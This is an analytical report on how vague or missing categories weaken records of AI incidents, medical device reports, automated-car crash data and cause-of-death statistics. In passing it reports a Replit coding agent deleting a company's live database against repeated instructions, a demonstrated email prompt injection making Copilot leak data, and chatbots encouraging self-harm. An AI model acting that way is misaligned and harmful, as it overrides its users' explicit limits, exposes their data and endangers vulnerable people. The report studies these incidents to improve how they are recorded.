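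NCMEC's wording allows for this, because its total covers files that staff judged to be AI-generated as well as other files, chats and activity connected to generative AI "in some way". In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus". If the account name was the reason, NCMEC's counting method had an over-broad category, as its form did, and a better checkbox alone would not have been enough.

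### The form or the reporter?

Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and the form. She says Amazon knowingly sent hundreds of thousands of useless reports when a few sentences of explanation would have prevented the confusion. But she argues that NCMEC controls the form and had known for a year that companies meant different things when they ticked the same box. Companies that file reports automatically and in bulk are unlikely to write an explanation in each one, so the form should ask what role AI played.

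NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a rebuild that would allow "more granular and clearer reporting". But it said that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to report, and that no form can make up for information they leave out. Amazon, for example, had left out even the file and its hash.

Several facts support NCMEC. Other companies that found CSAM in their training data used the same form and gave enough detail for the police to act on. Companies also rarely ticked the box for AI-generated files, although its official meaning for those files is clear. Reporting improved after Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the changes that NCMEC described in August. Amazon now has people check matches before it reports them, and it sends the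 files and their web addresses. X.AI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, includes the prompts that users typed to generate images. These changes in what companies send did not depend on a new AI field.

The best evidence for Pfefferkorn's argument is the 200,000 unexplained reports that remain after NCMEC removed Amazon's, because one careless company cannot account for them. The form also has tags for other features of a report, such as sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and contact between minors, but none for how someone used AI. Snapchat and Meta used these tags more after the inquiry, which suggests that companies will fill in a more detailed field if someone presses them to.

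A better form would have solved only part of the problem. If it had offered "found in training data" as an option, Amazon could have chosen it, and the newspapers would have had no reason to describe those reports as AI-generated. But unless someone had checked the matches, the new category would have held more than a million entries, nearly all of them false.

NCMEC could also have done more with the form it had. In March 2026 it sorted almost 200,000 of the non-Amazon reports by how people had used AI, apparently without any new field. It could have published a similar breakdown in July 2025, or at least warned that "AI-related" did not mean "AI-generated". It also had reason to ask questions, because reports from Amazon's AI account rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would not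 be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The two organisations already had ties, as Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

### Has the form changed?

The form's AI field had apparently not changed by May 2026. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software package for filing reports automatically, reproduces the form's structure as of March. Each file has one optional yes-or-no flag for generative AI, the report as a whole has none, and there are free-text boxes for anything else. The instructions for another reporting tool, ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*, listed the same single flag in May.

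The rebuild that NCMEC mentioned to Pfefferkorn is a three-year, $10 million project, with Amazon's cloud business among its backers. As of November 2026, NCMEC's *Modernizing the CyberTipline* promised faster processing and earlier identification of urgent cases, but did not mention new questions about AI.

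## What do existing records of AI incidents leave vague or blank?

The CyberTipline lost information in a single checkbox, and other records of AI incidents have similar gaps. Public databases usually show the harm and the industry, but rarely how the AI system failed. American regulators get most of their reports on medical devices and automated cars from companies. Companies know more than journalists do, but many of their reports are also vague or incomplete.

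### Most incidents have no detailed labels

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, none of them official, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

One of the main taxonomies, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, focuses on the harm an incident caused. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the database held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, so more than three-quarters of them had no CSET labels. Since blanks count towards the catch-all share, that share is above 75% for every CSET field.

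The missing labels are not spread evenly. Hoffmann notes that the incidents CSET first labelled were not a random sample, and incidents added since mid-2024 came too late for the project. The labels therefore contain very little about recent problems, such as mistakes by AI agents.

The other main taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted GMF labels on 188 of more than 750 incidents, about a quarter. The work involved may not be the main obstacle to labeling more. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, estimated that an annotator needs three to five minutes per incident if suitable labels already exist, and 20 to 30 minutes if not. At five minutes each, 1,200 incidents would take 100 hours. But their estimate comes from an early trial with expert annotators, and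 some incidents have far more news coverage to read than others.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the database's incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The ratings look complete, but "Negligible" is too broad because it also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. A reader therefore can't tell a trivial financial loss from an incident whose news coverage never mentioned money.

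### "Maybe", "unclear" and "potential"

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work. Their instructions, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, allowed them to answer "maybe" to many yes-or-no questions, but the word had several meanings:

- On whether the incident involved an AI system, "maybe" was for software that was hard to tell apart from ordinary automation or a fixed set of rules.
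- On whether anyone had deployed the system or sold it to users, it meant that there was too little information or that the use was unclear.
- On whether the technology's behaviour led to the harm, it meant that the link was unclear.

More facts would probably settle whether a company had sold the system, but an annotator could know exactly how the software worked and still be unsure whether it met the definition of AI. An analyst who sees only "maybe" doesn't know whether to look for more information or write a better definition.

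The instructions for missing facts also vary from field to field.

| Field | What to enter when the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|
| AI tools and methods | "Unclear" |
| AI task | "Unclear" |
| Type of data the system used | Nothing, although "unclear" is one of the suggested values |
| Whether discrimination occurred | "Unsure" if accounts conflict |
| Year and month | An estimate if the sources support one, otherwise nothing |

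Another field, for unusual operating conditions, is "most often blank" according to the instructions. A blank might mean that conditions were normal or that no news story described them.

According to the instructions, annotators will probably lack the information to fill in the two technical fields. The AI Incident Database's public *CSETv1 Charts* do not show how often that happened. They cover other fields, including the sector in which the incident occurred. Of 268 sector labels, three are "other" and one is "unclear", a catch-all share of 1.5%.

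The low catch-all share is a very good result, but a news story nearly always reveals the sector. The largest category, "information and communication", has 82 labels, or 31% of the total. It could include a social network, a search engine and a chatbot, which have little in common as sources of harm. The low share may therefore be partly due to broad categories, as it was in Gabon's death records.

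GMF annotators instead use the "known" and "potential" labels described earlier. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The news stories make it clear that the system's goal was translation. They also mention that Facebook used neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects, but they do not establish why this translation failed. The annotator uses earlier translation failures and expert knowledge to infer likely causes, such as limited training data.

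In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor processed, 49% of labels were "known" and 51% were "potential". The 49% figure probably overstates how much annotators knew about causes, because it includes labels for the systems' goals, which are nearly always known. The paper's averages imply about 49 labels for goals and 255 for methods and causes. If every goal label was "known", only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes were "known".

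These figures date from 2023, when the trial covered 12% of the database, so the split could be quite different now. The "potential" label is still better than "unclear" for most purposes, because an analyst can use the guesses or ignore them. The main danger is that annotators base their guesses partly on earlier incidents. If they misjudged the cause of the first few translation failures, they may repeat the mistake, and they are more likely to suggest a familiar cause than a new one.

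### Why news coverage seldom explains the cause

To find out why an AI system failed, an investigator needs to know what the user typed, what the system did, which version was running and whether anyone had recently changed its settings or permissions. Most of this information is in company logs. A journalist may have only a victim's account, a screenshot or a court filing, and can write an accurate story about the harm without the technical details.

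Often the journalist can't even find out which model was involved. Hoffmann points out that this makes it hard to distinguish misuse of an existing model from harm by a system built to cause it. For example, a person who makes a sexual deepfake might have evaded the safeguards of a general image generator or used an app built to undress people in photographs. Better safeguards might help in the first case, while the second may call for a ban on the app.

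Hoffmann classified harm as unintentional unless there was evidence that the developer had intended it. This rule is reasonable, and she states it openly, but it counts some cases of unknown intent as unintentional. A reader who sees only the totals would probably underestimate intentional harm.

The company may not have the answers either. Paeth and colleagues note that customers often adapt a model or connect it to other software, and that the model's behaviour depends on the text each user supplies. If nobody saved that text, the developer may not be able to reconstruct what happened.

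News coverage can also make it hard to count events. Journalists often combine several events into one story, and the AI Incident Database may then have a single entry for all of them. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which described two cases of harm, and 12 for 2025, which described between 10,014 and 110,025.

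Most of the 2025 cases presumably come from three entries that summarise many events, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of recorded cases at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much the problem grew. The case count depends heavily on what organisations chose to announce in 2025.

### A registry with compulsory technical fields

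Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry partly because other databases did not consistently record technical details. The version published in September 2026 has 487 records of failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents, drawn from sources that include news, security advisories, company disclosures and court records. Each record must have an entry for how the incident began, how independently the agent was acting and what its safeguards did. If the source doesn't include this information, the coder must mark the field as missing.

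The results show how little even these more technical sources reveal:

| Field | Vague or missing | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Access the agent had through its tools | 487 unknown | 100% |
| What the safeguards did | 390 with nothing in the source | 80% |
| How the incident began | 113 in "other" | 23% |

The registry sorts the ways an incident can begin into eight groups, such as hidden instructions in a web page, deliberate misuse and unprovoked mistakes. The 113 records in "other" are the easiest to improve, because the registry also keeps each coder's original description, which somebody could use to create new groups. But rereading can't recover what access an agent had if that information wasn't in the source.

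Kumar and colleagues dropped the emptiest fields from their statistical analysis. They were clearly right to drop the safeguards field. Only 97 records had an answer for it, and people seldom publish reports about safeguards that worked, so analyzing those 97 would have made safeguards look less effective than they are.

One field in the registry has no blanks. It uses codes from a list of ten security risks by OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. All 451 records within the list's scope have at least one code, and the other 36 are marked "out of scope". But 175 of the 451 got their codes only from rules that Kumar and colleagues applied mostly to other fields, and they warn that complete coverage does not validate the codes.

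The registry also shows that "incident" can be too broad a category. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but there was no evidence that any customer had been harmed. The registry records harm as "realised" in the Replit case but not in the Copilot case.

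Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. The share is 89% for real-world attacks and failures without an attacker, but under 2% for weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. If researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the overall share will fall, even if agents do just as much damage.

Coders also had to decide whether the agent itself had acted, rather than been attacked or given advice that a person followed. They marked this as debatable in 113 records (by coincidence, the same number as in "other"). Of the 315 clear cases of agent action, 100 (32%) involved realised harm. That share rises to 42% if only the debatable records with realised harm are added, and falls to 27% if only those without it are added.

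The bounds given earlier cover only the doubts that the coders flagged. There is no measure of agreement between independent coders, so other labels may be just as open to dispute. The share of records involving realised harm also depends on the choice of sources. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, it is 24%, but it rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

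### Medical devices: nine in ten reports say "malfunction"

Medical device manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain problems to the FDA. The reports go into the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or contained "No information".

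| Missing information | AI devices | Devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The figure of 73% may be too high. The paper lists 509 blanks and 101 entries of "No information" for that field, which is 65% of the reports.)

Location matters more for AI than for most devices, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. But the location field is nearly useless for other devices too, so its emptiness is mainly a problem with MAUDE as a whole. AI reports differ more from other device reports in the date and the reporter's details.

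Those differences may not be due to AI. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor used with a phone app, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). The averages therefore depend heavily on how two companies and their customers fill in reports. Comparing the glucose monitor with other home glucose monitors would be more informative than comparing it with medical devices in general.

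Some of the missing facts were hard to get. DarioHealth, which makes the glucose monitor, wrote in one report that the user had refused to help its staff investigate. In another, it wrote that it had tried several times to contact the user and received no reply. A stricter form would not have helped in either case.

The event type field is much more complete, but it provides little information. MAUDE has three types (malfunction, injury and death), and 91% of the AI reports are malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. The field's entropy is about 0.46 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the three types were equally common.

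The malfunctions have little in common. They include the laboratory system misidentifying microbes, a heart monitor failing to send emergency alerts to the right people, and a wrong glucose reading caused by the user's expired test strips. Babic and colleagues found that many supposed malfunctions were mistakes by a user, technician or analyst. The label "malfunction" does not distinguish these mistakes from errors by the AI, or show how serious the problem was.

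"Malfunction" is an even worse description of some failures typical of AI. A malfunction is reportable if the device fails to work as intended and would be likely to cause death or serious injury if the failure recurred. Babic and colleagues ask what this would mean for a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily failed, since its estimate left a 20% chance of that outcome. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, and nobody could discover this from a report about one patient.

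The same difficulty applies to drift, when a model performs worse because the world has changed since its training. The link between symptoms and disease may have shifted, or the hospital may now treat a different mix of patients. No part breaks, and there may be no particular day on which the device stopped working. Bias is similar. If a skin-cancer program too often mistakes harmless moles for cancer in pale patients, each mistake looks like an ordinary false alarm, and someone has to compare groups of patients to see the pattern.

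Most of these problems will probably never reach MAUDE, because no single event qualifies for a report. If one does, the label "malfunction" doesn't show what kind of problem it was. Adding "drift" and "bias" to the list would help only if somebody had already compared results across many patients. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device.

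The more specific event types can also mislead. The only two deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose monitor, and both reports suggested that the device was not to blame. In another case, a heart test missed a problem and the company filed the event as an injury. Its investigation then found that an analyst had made the mistake, not the software. MAUDE appears to record what happened to the patient, which readers can easily mistake for what the device did.

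### Do vague reports predict recalls?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide some evidence that devices with vague reports are more likely to be recalled, as we might expect if such reports hide serious faults. They studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and sorted the problems into 27 international categories, one of which is "insufficient information".

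Eighteen devices had at least one problem coded "insufficient information", and nine of them (50%) were recalled, compared with 3.8% of the other 885 devices. This comparison exaggerates the difference because 826 of those other devices had no reports or notices and were rarely recalled. The published figures allow a fairer comparison among the 77 devices that had some report or notice. Of the 59 without an "insufficient information" code, 12 (20%) were recalled.

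After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device characteristics, the code was associated with about three times the rate of recall. The 95% interval runs from 0.90 to 12.87, so the data are compatible with no effect or a very large one.

Ren and colleagues suggest that vague reports may conceal dangerous malfunctions, which is plausible, but there are other explanations. The analysis recorded only whether a device had ever received each code, so a device with hundreds of reports is more likely to have at least one vague report. It is also more likely to have a fault that leads to a recall. The data run to August 2024 and apparently include reports filed after a recall, some of which could have been prompted by publicity about it. The study gives regulators a reason to follow up on vague reports, but it does not show that a vague report is a warning sign in itself.

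Missing information about a device's original testing followed a similar pattern. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a published clinical study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for the 180 devices where this information was missing. An analyst who dropped those 180 devices, or assumed that they resembled the rest, would have overlooked a group recalled almost as often as the devices without a published study.

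### Automated cars: the unknowns left out of the charts

Companies tell NHTSA whether Level 2 driver assistance or an automated driving system, which does the driving itself, was in use before a crash. NHTSA's charts omit reports where the company answered "Unknown, see Narrative".

NHTSA does not state on its web page how many reports this affects, so readers of the charts cannot judge how much is missing. NHTSA could easily publish a catch-all share alongside the charts by dividing the number of crashes in its "Other" file by the number in all its files, using only the latest version of each report.

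The omission matters more because the unknowns are probably not a random sample of crashes. Automated driving systems tend to record a crash in detail, while cars with Level 2 assistance often record much less, so most of the unknowns are likely to be Level 2 crashes. If so, the charts understate those crashes in particular. Comparisons between manufacturers have a similar problem, because a company whose cars transmit more data may learn of more crashes and so look more dangerous.

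Specific answers can also be wrong. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes reported Level 2 assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and it is working with them to correct the records. Measuring the share of catch-all answers would not reveal these errors. A missing or wrong vehicle identification number can also make one crash appear as two, because NHTSA uses details such as this number to recognise when two companies have reported the same crash.

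Other gaps affect the public but not NHTSA. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative, the version of the automation system, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Outside researchers would need the version to check whether crashes became more common after a software update. In the data up to June 2025, a version number was redacted if the company had claimed confidentiality, whether or not NHTSA had accepted the claim.

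The order's current terms date from June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies if a vehicle with an automated driving system was in use and the crash required a tow. Reports of certain less serious crashes involving automated driving systems are due by the middle of the following month.

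Before the change, companies had one day to report many of the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), commenters complained that the one-day deadline made inaccurate reports more likely, and NHTSA's own follow-up often did not begin for several days anyway. The longer deadline should give companies time to fill in some unknowns before they file.

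But NHTSA also removed the ten-day update and narrowed the duty to correct a report later. Companies used to have to report any important new information, but now they have to update only nine fields, including the automation in use, the severity of injuries and the narrative. Road conditions are not among the nine, so a company that enters "unknown" for the road surface and later learns it was icy may not have to correct that field, although the ice might be important enough to add to the narrative.

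In May 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year extension of the order and, after considering 14 public comments, decided to keep these terms. It expects companies to update about 9% of their initial reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems. These low figures could mean that the first reports are usually complete, or that companies rarely learn more. NHTSA could show which by publishing how many fields are marked "unknown" in the first and last versions of each report.

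## What have cause-of-death statistics learned about uninformative codes?

In 1840 William Farr, who compiled Britain's cause-of-death statistics, criticised vague categories such as "sudden death", "old age" and "visitation of God", though he admitted that in some cases nobody could identify a particular cause. Naghavi, Makela and colleagues (2010), in *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*, judge that all his criticisms still apply. Researchers have measured the problem in millions of records and tried several remedies, so the evidence is much better than what AI incident databases can offer so far.

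### From a death to a statistic

The doctor who certifies a death writes down the chain of events that led to it. The top line gives the immediate cause, and the lines below work back to the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain. A separate part of the certificate lists other conditions that contributed. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham et al., 2021) gives the example of a child who catches pneumonia, does not get adequate treatment and dies of sepsis. Pneumonia is the underlying cause because it started the chain that led to sepsis.

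Each condition on a death certificate gets a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Norway, Brazil and the United States use rule-based software to select one code as the underlying cause, and most published statistics count only that one. If the doctor writes only "sepsis", the software selects the code for sepsis, even though the sepsis could have started with malaria, diabetes or a road accident, which call for very different prevention.

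"Sepsis" is therefore a garbage code when it appears as the underlying cause. Naghavi and colleagues sort garbage codes by what is wrong with them:

- conditions that cannot be an underlying cause, such as senility or sudden death
- intermediate steps, such as heart failure or sepsis
- final events, such as cardiac arrest
- diseases without their particular type, such as cancer of unknown site

This typology is useful for training doctors, but it does not show which codes do the most damage. *Improving the quality of cause of death data for public health policy* (Naghavi, Richards and colleagues, 2020) ranks the codes by how badly they could mislead policymakers. The ranking starts from three broad groups of causes: communicable diseases, non-communicable diseases and injuries.

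| Level | Where the true cause could be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most harmful) | Any of the three groups | Septicaemia |
| 2 | One group, or at most two | Essential hypertension |
| 3 | One chapter of the ICD | Cancer of unknown site |
| 4 (least harmful) | One disease or type of injury | Unspecified stroke |

Researchers call levels 1 and 2 major garbage codes, and levels 3 and 4 minor ones. "Unspecified stroke" is still useful to a health minister deciding how much to spend on stroke care, but not to a researcher comparing types of stroke. The code may also be the most accurate answer the doctor can give, because telling the main types apart usually takes a CT or MRI scan, and many hospitals in poorer countries have no scanner.

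### How common are garbage codes?

In the United States, 9.9% of deaths from 1999 to 2011 had a garbage code (Foreman, Naghavi and Ezzati, 2016, *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data*). The share was 22.6% in Norway from 2018 to 2023 (Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2026, *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records*) and 44.4% in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro from 1998 to 2023 (Carvalho, 2026, *Garbage codes as the underlying cause of death*).

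The American figure is not comparable with the other two because the studies counted different codes as garbage. Foreman and colleagues sorted deaths into 25 causes, with a single category for all strokes, so they had no reason to treat an unspecified stroke as garbage. The Norwegian and Brazilian studies used longer lists of garbage codes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates deaths and illness by cause.

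Norway and Rio de Janeiro used different editions of the list, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In 2023, level 1 codes alone made up 22.9% of deaths in Rio de Janeiro, more than all four levels together in Norway (21.5%).

Some rich countries also give many deaths garbage codes. *Are cause of death data fit for purpose?* reports that one in three deaths in France has a garbage code, and that "old age" accounts for a fifth of Japan's garbage codes. In Sweden, the share of deaths with garbage codes fell only from 29.0% in 1997 to 25.5% in 2023, according to *Regional and educational disparities in inaccurately coded deaths in Sweden, 1997–2023*.

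### How to score a partly informative code

A simple count of garbage codes gives "unspecified stroke" the same weight as "cause unknown". The vital statistics performance index, which Phillips and colleagues designed to compare national death records, instead uses this formula:

garbage score = (uninformative codes + 0.5 × partly informative codes) / all deaths

If a country has 1,000 deaths, 50 with uninformative codes and 200 with partly informative ones, its score is 15% when partly informative codes are given a weight of 0.5. A country with 150 uninformative codes in 1,000 deaths and no partly informative ones would also score 15%. The two countries tie only because of that weight, which is arbitrary. With a weight of 0.25, the first country would score 10% and look better than the second, and with 0.75 it would score 20% and look worse.

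The index then uses the simulations described earlier to convert the garbage score into an estimate of accuracy. It multiplies this by similar estimates for incomplete registration, short lists of causes, missing ages or sexes, and medically impossible diagnoses. For example, if garbage codes alone would reduce accuracy to 87% and impossible diagnoses alone would reduce it to 92%, the combined score is 80%. Late or irregular publication lowers the score further. In the simulations, accuracy fell fastest when deaths went unregistered.

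The Global Burden of Disease study later adopted a simpler rating that counts only major garbage codes. This avoids choosing a weight of 0.5 for minor codes, but in effect gives them a weight of zero. An AI incident database could measure the weight instead. If an expert reclassified a sample of unspecified reports, an analyst could calculate what share of the uncertainty about their type had already been removed by the unspecified code.

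### Redistribution, step by step

Analysts can try to estimate the total deaths from each cause even if nobody can recover the true cause of each death. In redistribution, they identify the garbage codes, list the causes that each code could stand for, and decide what fraction of its deaths to move to each cause. The simplest method, proportional redistribution, divides these deaths in the same proportions as the deaths with specific codes, separately for each age group, sex, place and year.

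Suppose a region records 1,000 stroke deaths among men in their seventies. Of these, 480 are ischaemic (caused by a blocked blood vessel), 320 are haemorrhagic (caused by bleeding) and 200 are unspecified. Ischaemic strokes make up 60% of the 800 specified deaths, so an analyst reassigns 60% of the unspecified deaths (120) to ischaemic stroke and the other 80 to haemorrhagic stroke.

| | Recorded | After redistribution | Truth if all unspecified strokes were ischaemic |
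|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic | 480 | 600 | 680 |
| Haemorrhagic | 320 | 400 | 320 |
| Unspecified | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The result is correct only if doctors leave out the type at the same rate for both kinds of stroke. If all 200 unspecified strokes were ischaemic, the original count of haemorrhagic strokes would be right, and redistribution would overstate it by a quarter.

The calculation also adds no information about the mix of strokes. Haemorrhagic strokes are 40% of the specified deaths both before and after redistribution. Redistribution improves comparisons with other causes or places, because a region with many unspecified strokes no longer seems to have few strokes of either type.

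Johnson and colleagues call it a strong assumption that vague coding does not depend on the true cause, but they used proportional redistribution for 39.6% of the garbage-coded deaths in their data. For most of the others they used one of two methods that draw on more evidence:

- **Multiple-cause analysis** uses certificates that mention a condition such as sepsis but also give a valid underlying cause. A statistical model estimates which diseases tend to lead to sepsis, and the analyst applies those proportions to deaths recorded only as sepsis.
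- **Negative correlation** relies on the tendency of specific codes to become more common as vague ones decline. If better coding mostly adds ischaemic strokes, for instance, many of the unspecified strokes were probably ischaemic.

Multiple-cause analysis uses the project's existing estimates of deaths from each cause, so a mistake in one edition can carry over into the next.

Redistribution can considerably change the rankings and trends of causes of death. After redistribution and some other corrections, opioid use disorders moved from 141st to 16th in the ranking of causes of death in the United States for 2015. In 2010, Naghavi and colleagues reported that deaths from transport injuries in Bulgaria seemed to be slowly declining in the original records, but the redistributed data showed them increasing.

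Such corrections are hard to verify. Foreman and colleagues reassigned 25% of heart failure deaths among American men aged 70 to 74 to ischaemic heart disease. They cite one method that reassigned 53% of American heart failure deaths to that cause, and another that reassigned 100% for men over 50 in developed countries. The age groups differ, but probably not enough to explain such different results.

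Nobody has a large set of garbage-coded deaths with known true causes against which to check redistribution, partly because deaths with an autopsy or detailed medical records seldom get a garbage code. Some indirect support is that redistribution raised recorded maternal deaths by 40% on average, which is within the range that separate audits had found. But Foreman and colleagues warn that their method would fail if doctors had mostly misdiagnosed the patient, rather than identified the disease and entered it in the wrong place on the death certificate.

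Redistribution is even harder for a new disease, because it can only move deaths to causes already on the list. *Measuring misclassification of Covid-19 as garbage codes* (França, Ishitani and colleagues, 2022) investigated 1,365 deaths in Brazil to see how often Covid-19 deaths had been recorded under garbage codes. Redistribution using proportions from pre-2020 certificates would have assigned all the missed Covid-19 deaths to older diseases.

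### Electronic certificates in Norway

The best recent evidence on preventing garbage codes comes from Norway's move from paper to electronic death certificates. Forthun and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate across 248,225 deaths from 2018 to 2023. Doctors certified 74 of these deaths electronically in 2018. The electronic form became compulsory in 2022 and was used for 99.4% of deaths in 2023.

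On the electronic form, the doctor types a diagnosis or code and a menu shows matching causes. Since 2020, doctors who enter only an ill-defined diagnosis have also seen a message requesting a more specific one. The registry published online guidance and ran courses, and its staff can send questions to the doctor through the system.

Garbage codes made up 25.6% of paper certificates and 20.1% of electronic ones. After adjustment for age, sex and place of death, a garbage code was 21% less likely on an electronic certificate. The share for all deaths fell as more doctors switched:

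| Garbage codes as a share of all deaths | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Major (levels 1 and 2) | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Minor (levels 3 and 4) | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| All | 25.6% | 21.5% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement was in minor codes, which do the least harm to policy. Level 2 codes declined, but level 1 codes increased slightly.

Two level 4 codes account for about two-thirds of the difference between paper and electronic certificates. Unspecified pneumonia was the underlying cause on 3.2% of paper certificates and 0.7% of electronic ones, and for unspecified stroke the shares were 2.1% and 0.9%. Some of this gain in precision is small, because "unspecified bacterial pneumonia", a slightly more precise garbage code, became more common as unspecified pneumonia declined.

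A menu can help a doctor who knows more than they would have written by hand, but not one who doesn't know why the patient died. Among garbage-coded certificates, 27.6% of paper ones also contained a more informative code, compared with 21.1% of electronic ones. This suggests that missing knowledge accounted for a larger share of the garbage codes that remained on electronic certificates.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the form. The institutions that switched first may have had more motivated and experienced doctors, and the pandemic may have made doctors more careful about respiratory infections. The two codes were also declining before the change. *Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019* (Ellingsen, Alfsen and colleagues, 2022) found that unspecified strokes fell from 6.5% of deaths in the late 1990s to 2.4% in 2015–2019, when nearly all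 certificates were still on paper.

The study provides even less evidence about the automatic message. Only about 1,300 deaths had electronic certificates before 2020, too few for a good comparison. The message also appears only for codes on the World Health Organization's list of ill-defined causes, which is shorter than the list of garbage codes. Forthun and colleagues also caution that a more specific code is not necessarily correct. If doctors choose whatever the menu suggests first, it could replace vague codes with specific but wrong ones.

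Deaths with an "unknown" cause became more common while deaths with no certificate or no recorded cause became rarer. Some deaths may have moved from the missing group to the unknown group, which would be progress. The catch-all share of an AI incident database could rise for the same reason if more people report incidents.

### Training the people who fill in the form

*Saving lives through certifying deaths* compared paper death certificates in Peru with online certificates from doctors with and without training in certification. The underlying cause was an ill-defined condition on 52.0% of the paper certificates, 45.4% of the online ones without training and 38.9% of the online ones with training. The online form and the training were each associated with a reduction of about 6.5 percentage points, but the groups were not randomised, so other differences between them may have contributed.

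Gamage, Mahesh and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of training interventions to improve quality of medical certification*, reviewed 24 training programmes. Four of them, which trained doctors in different countries, reported ill-defined underlying causes before and after:

| Country | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 39.1% | 18.7% |
| Philippines | 28.6% | 15.5% |
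| Myanmar | 44.5% | 32.7% |
| Sri Lanka | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Gamage and colleagues left out Sri Lanka as an outlier and estimated that training reduced the share of ill-defined causes by 15 percentage points. With Sri Lanka included, the estimated reduction was 10 points, with a 95% interval from an increase of 3 points to a reduction of 22. They rate the evidence as low certainty because none of these programmes had a control group. Sri Lanka's share more than doubled, which its limited room for improvement does not explain.

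The kind of training seems to matter. In a randomised American trial included in the review, the share of doctors who identified the cause of death correctly rose from 15% to 91% among those who attended a 45-minute workshop, and from 16% to 55% among those given a printed handout. Some of the benefit may fade. In a Canadian evaluation that used mock certificates, doctors left out the underlying cause 15% of the time before a training session, 2% immediately afterwards and 10% two months later. Only 24 doctors took the last test, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

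### Going back to ask

In 2005 Brazil's Ministry of Health began a national programme to investigate ill-defined deaths, with enquiries at hospitals and the homes of people who had died. *Changes in the quality of cause-of-death statistics in Brazil* (França, Ishitani and colleagues, 2020) found that between 1996 and 2016, level 1 codes fell from 20.7% to 12.5% of male deaths and from 25.1% to 14.0% of female deaths.

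Some milder garbage codes became more common. For example, unspecified pneumonia rose from 3.5% to 5.5% of male deaths and from 4.1% to 7.2% of female deaths. This could partly be an improvement, if investigators at least identified a disease for deaths that would otherwise have stayed ill-defined. França and colleagues regard the investigations as effective, but the whole country took part, so there is no comparison group.

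Rio de Janeiro did not have the same lasting improvement. Level 1 codes accounted for 22.9% of deaths in both 1998 and 2023. The share for all garbage codes dropped to 38.1% in 2021 but was back at 46.3% in 2023. Carvalho suggests that stricter investigation during the pandemic may explain the dip. Doctors also had a new, specific and closely watched cause to record, Covid-19, which could have lowered the share even if they were no more careful than before.

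In Rio de Janeiro, 16.6% of infant deaths had garbage codes, compared with 53.2% of deaths at age 80 or over. Brazilian law requires an investigation of every infant's death, but age probably explains much of this difference, because only about 3% of infant deaths in Norway had garbage codes between 1996 and 2019.

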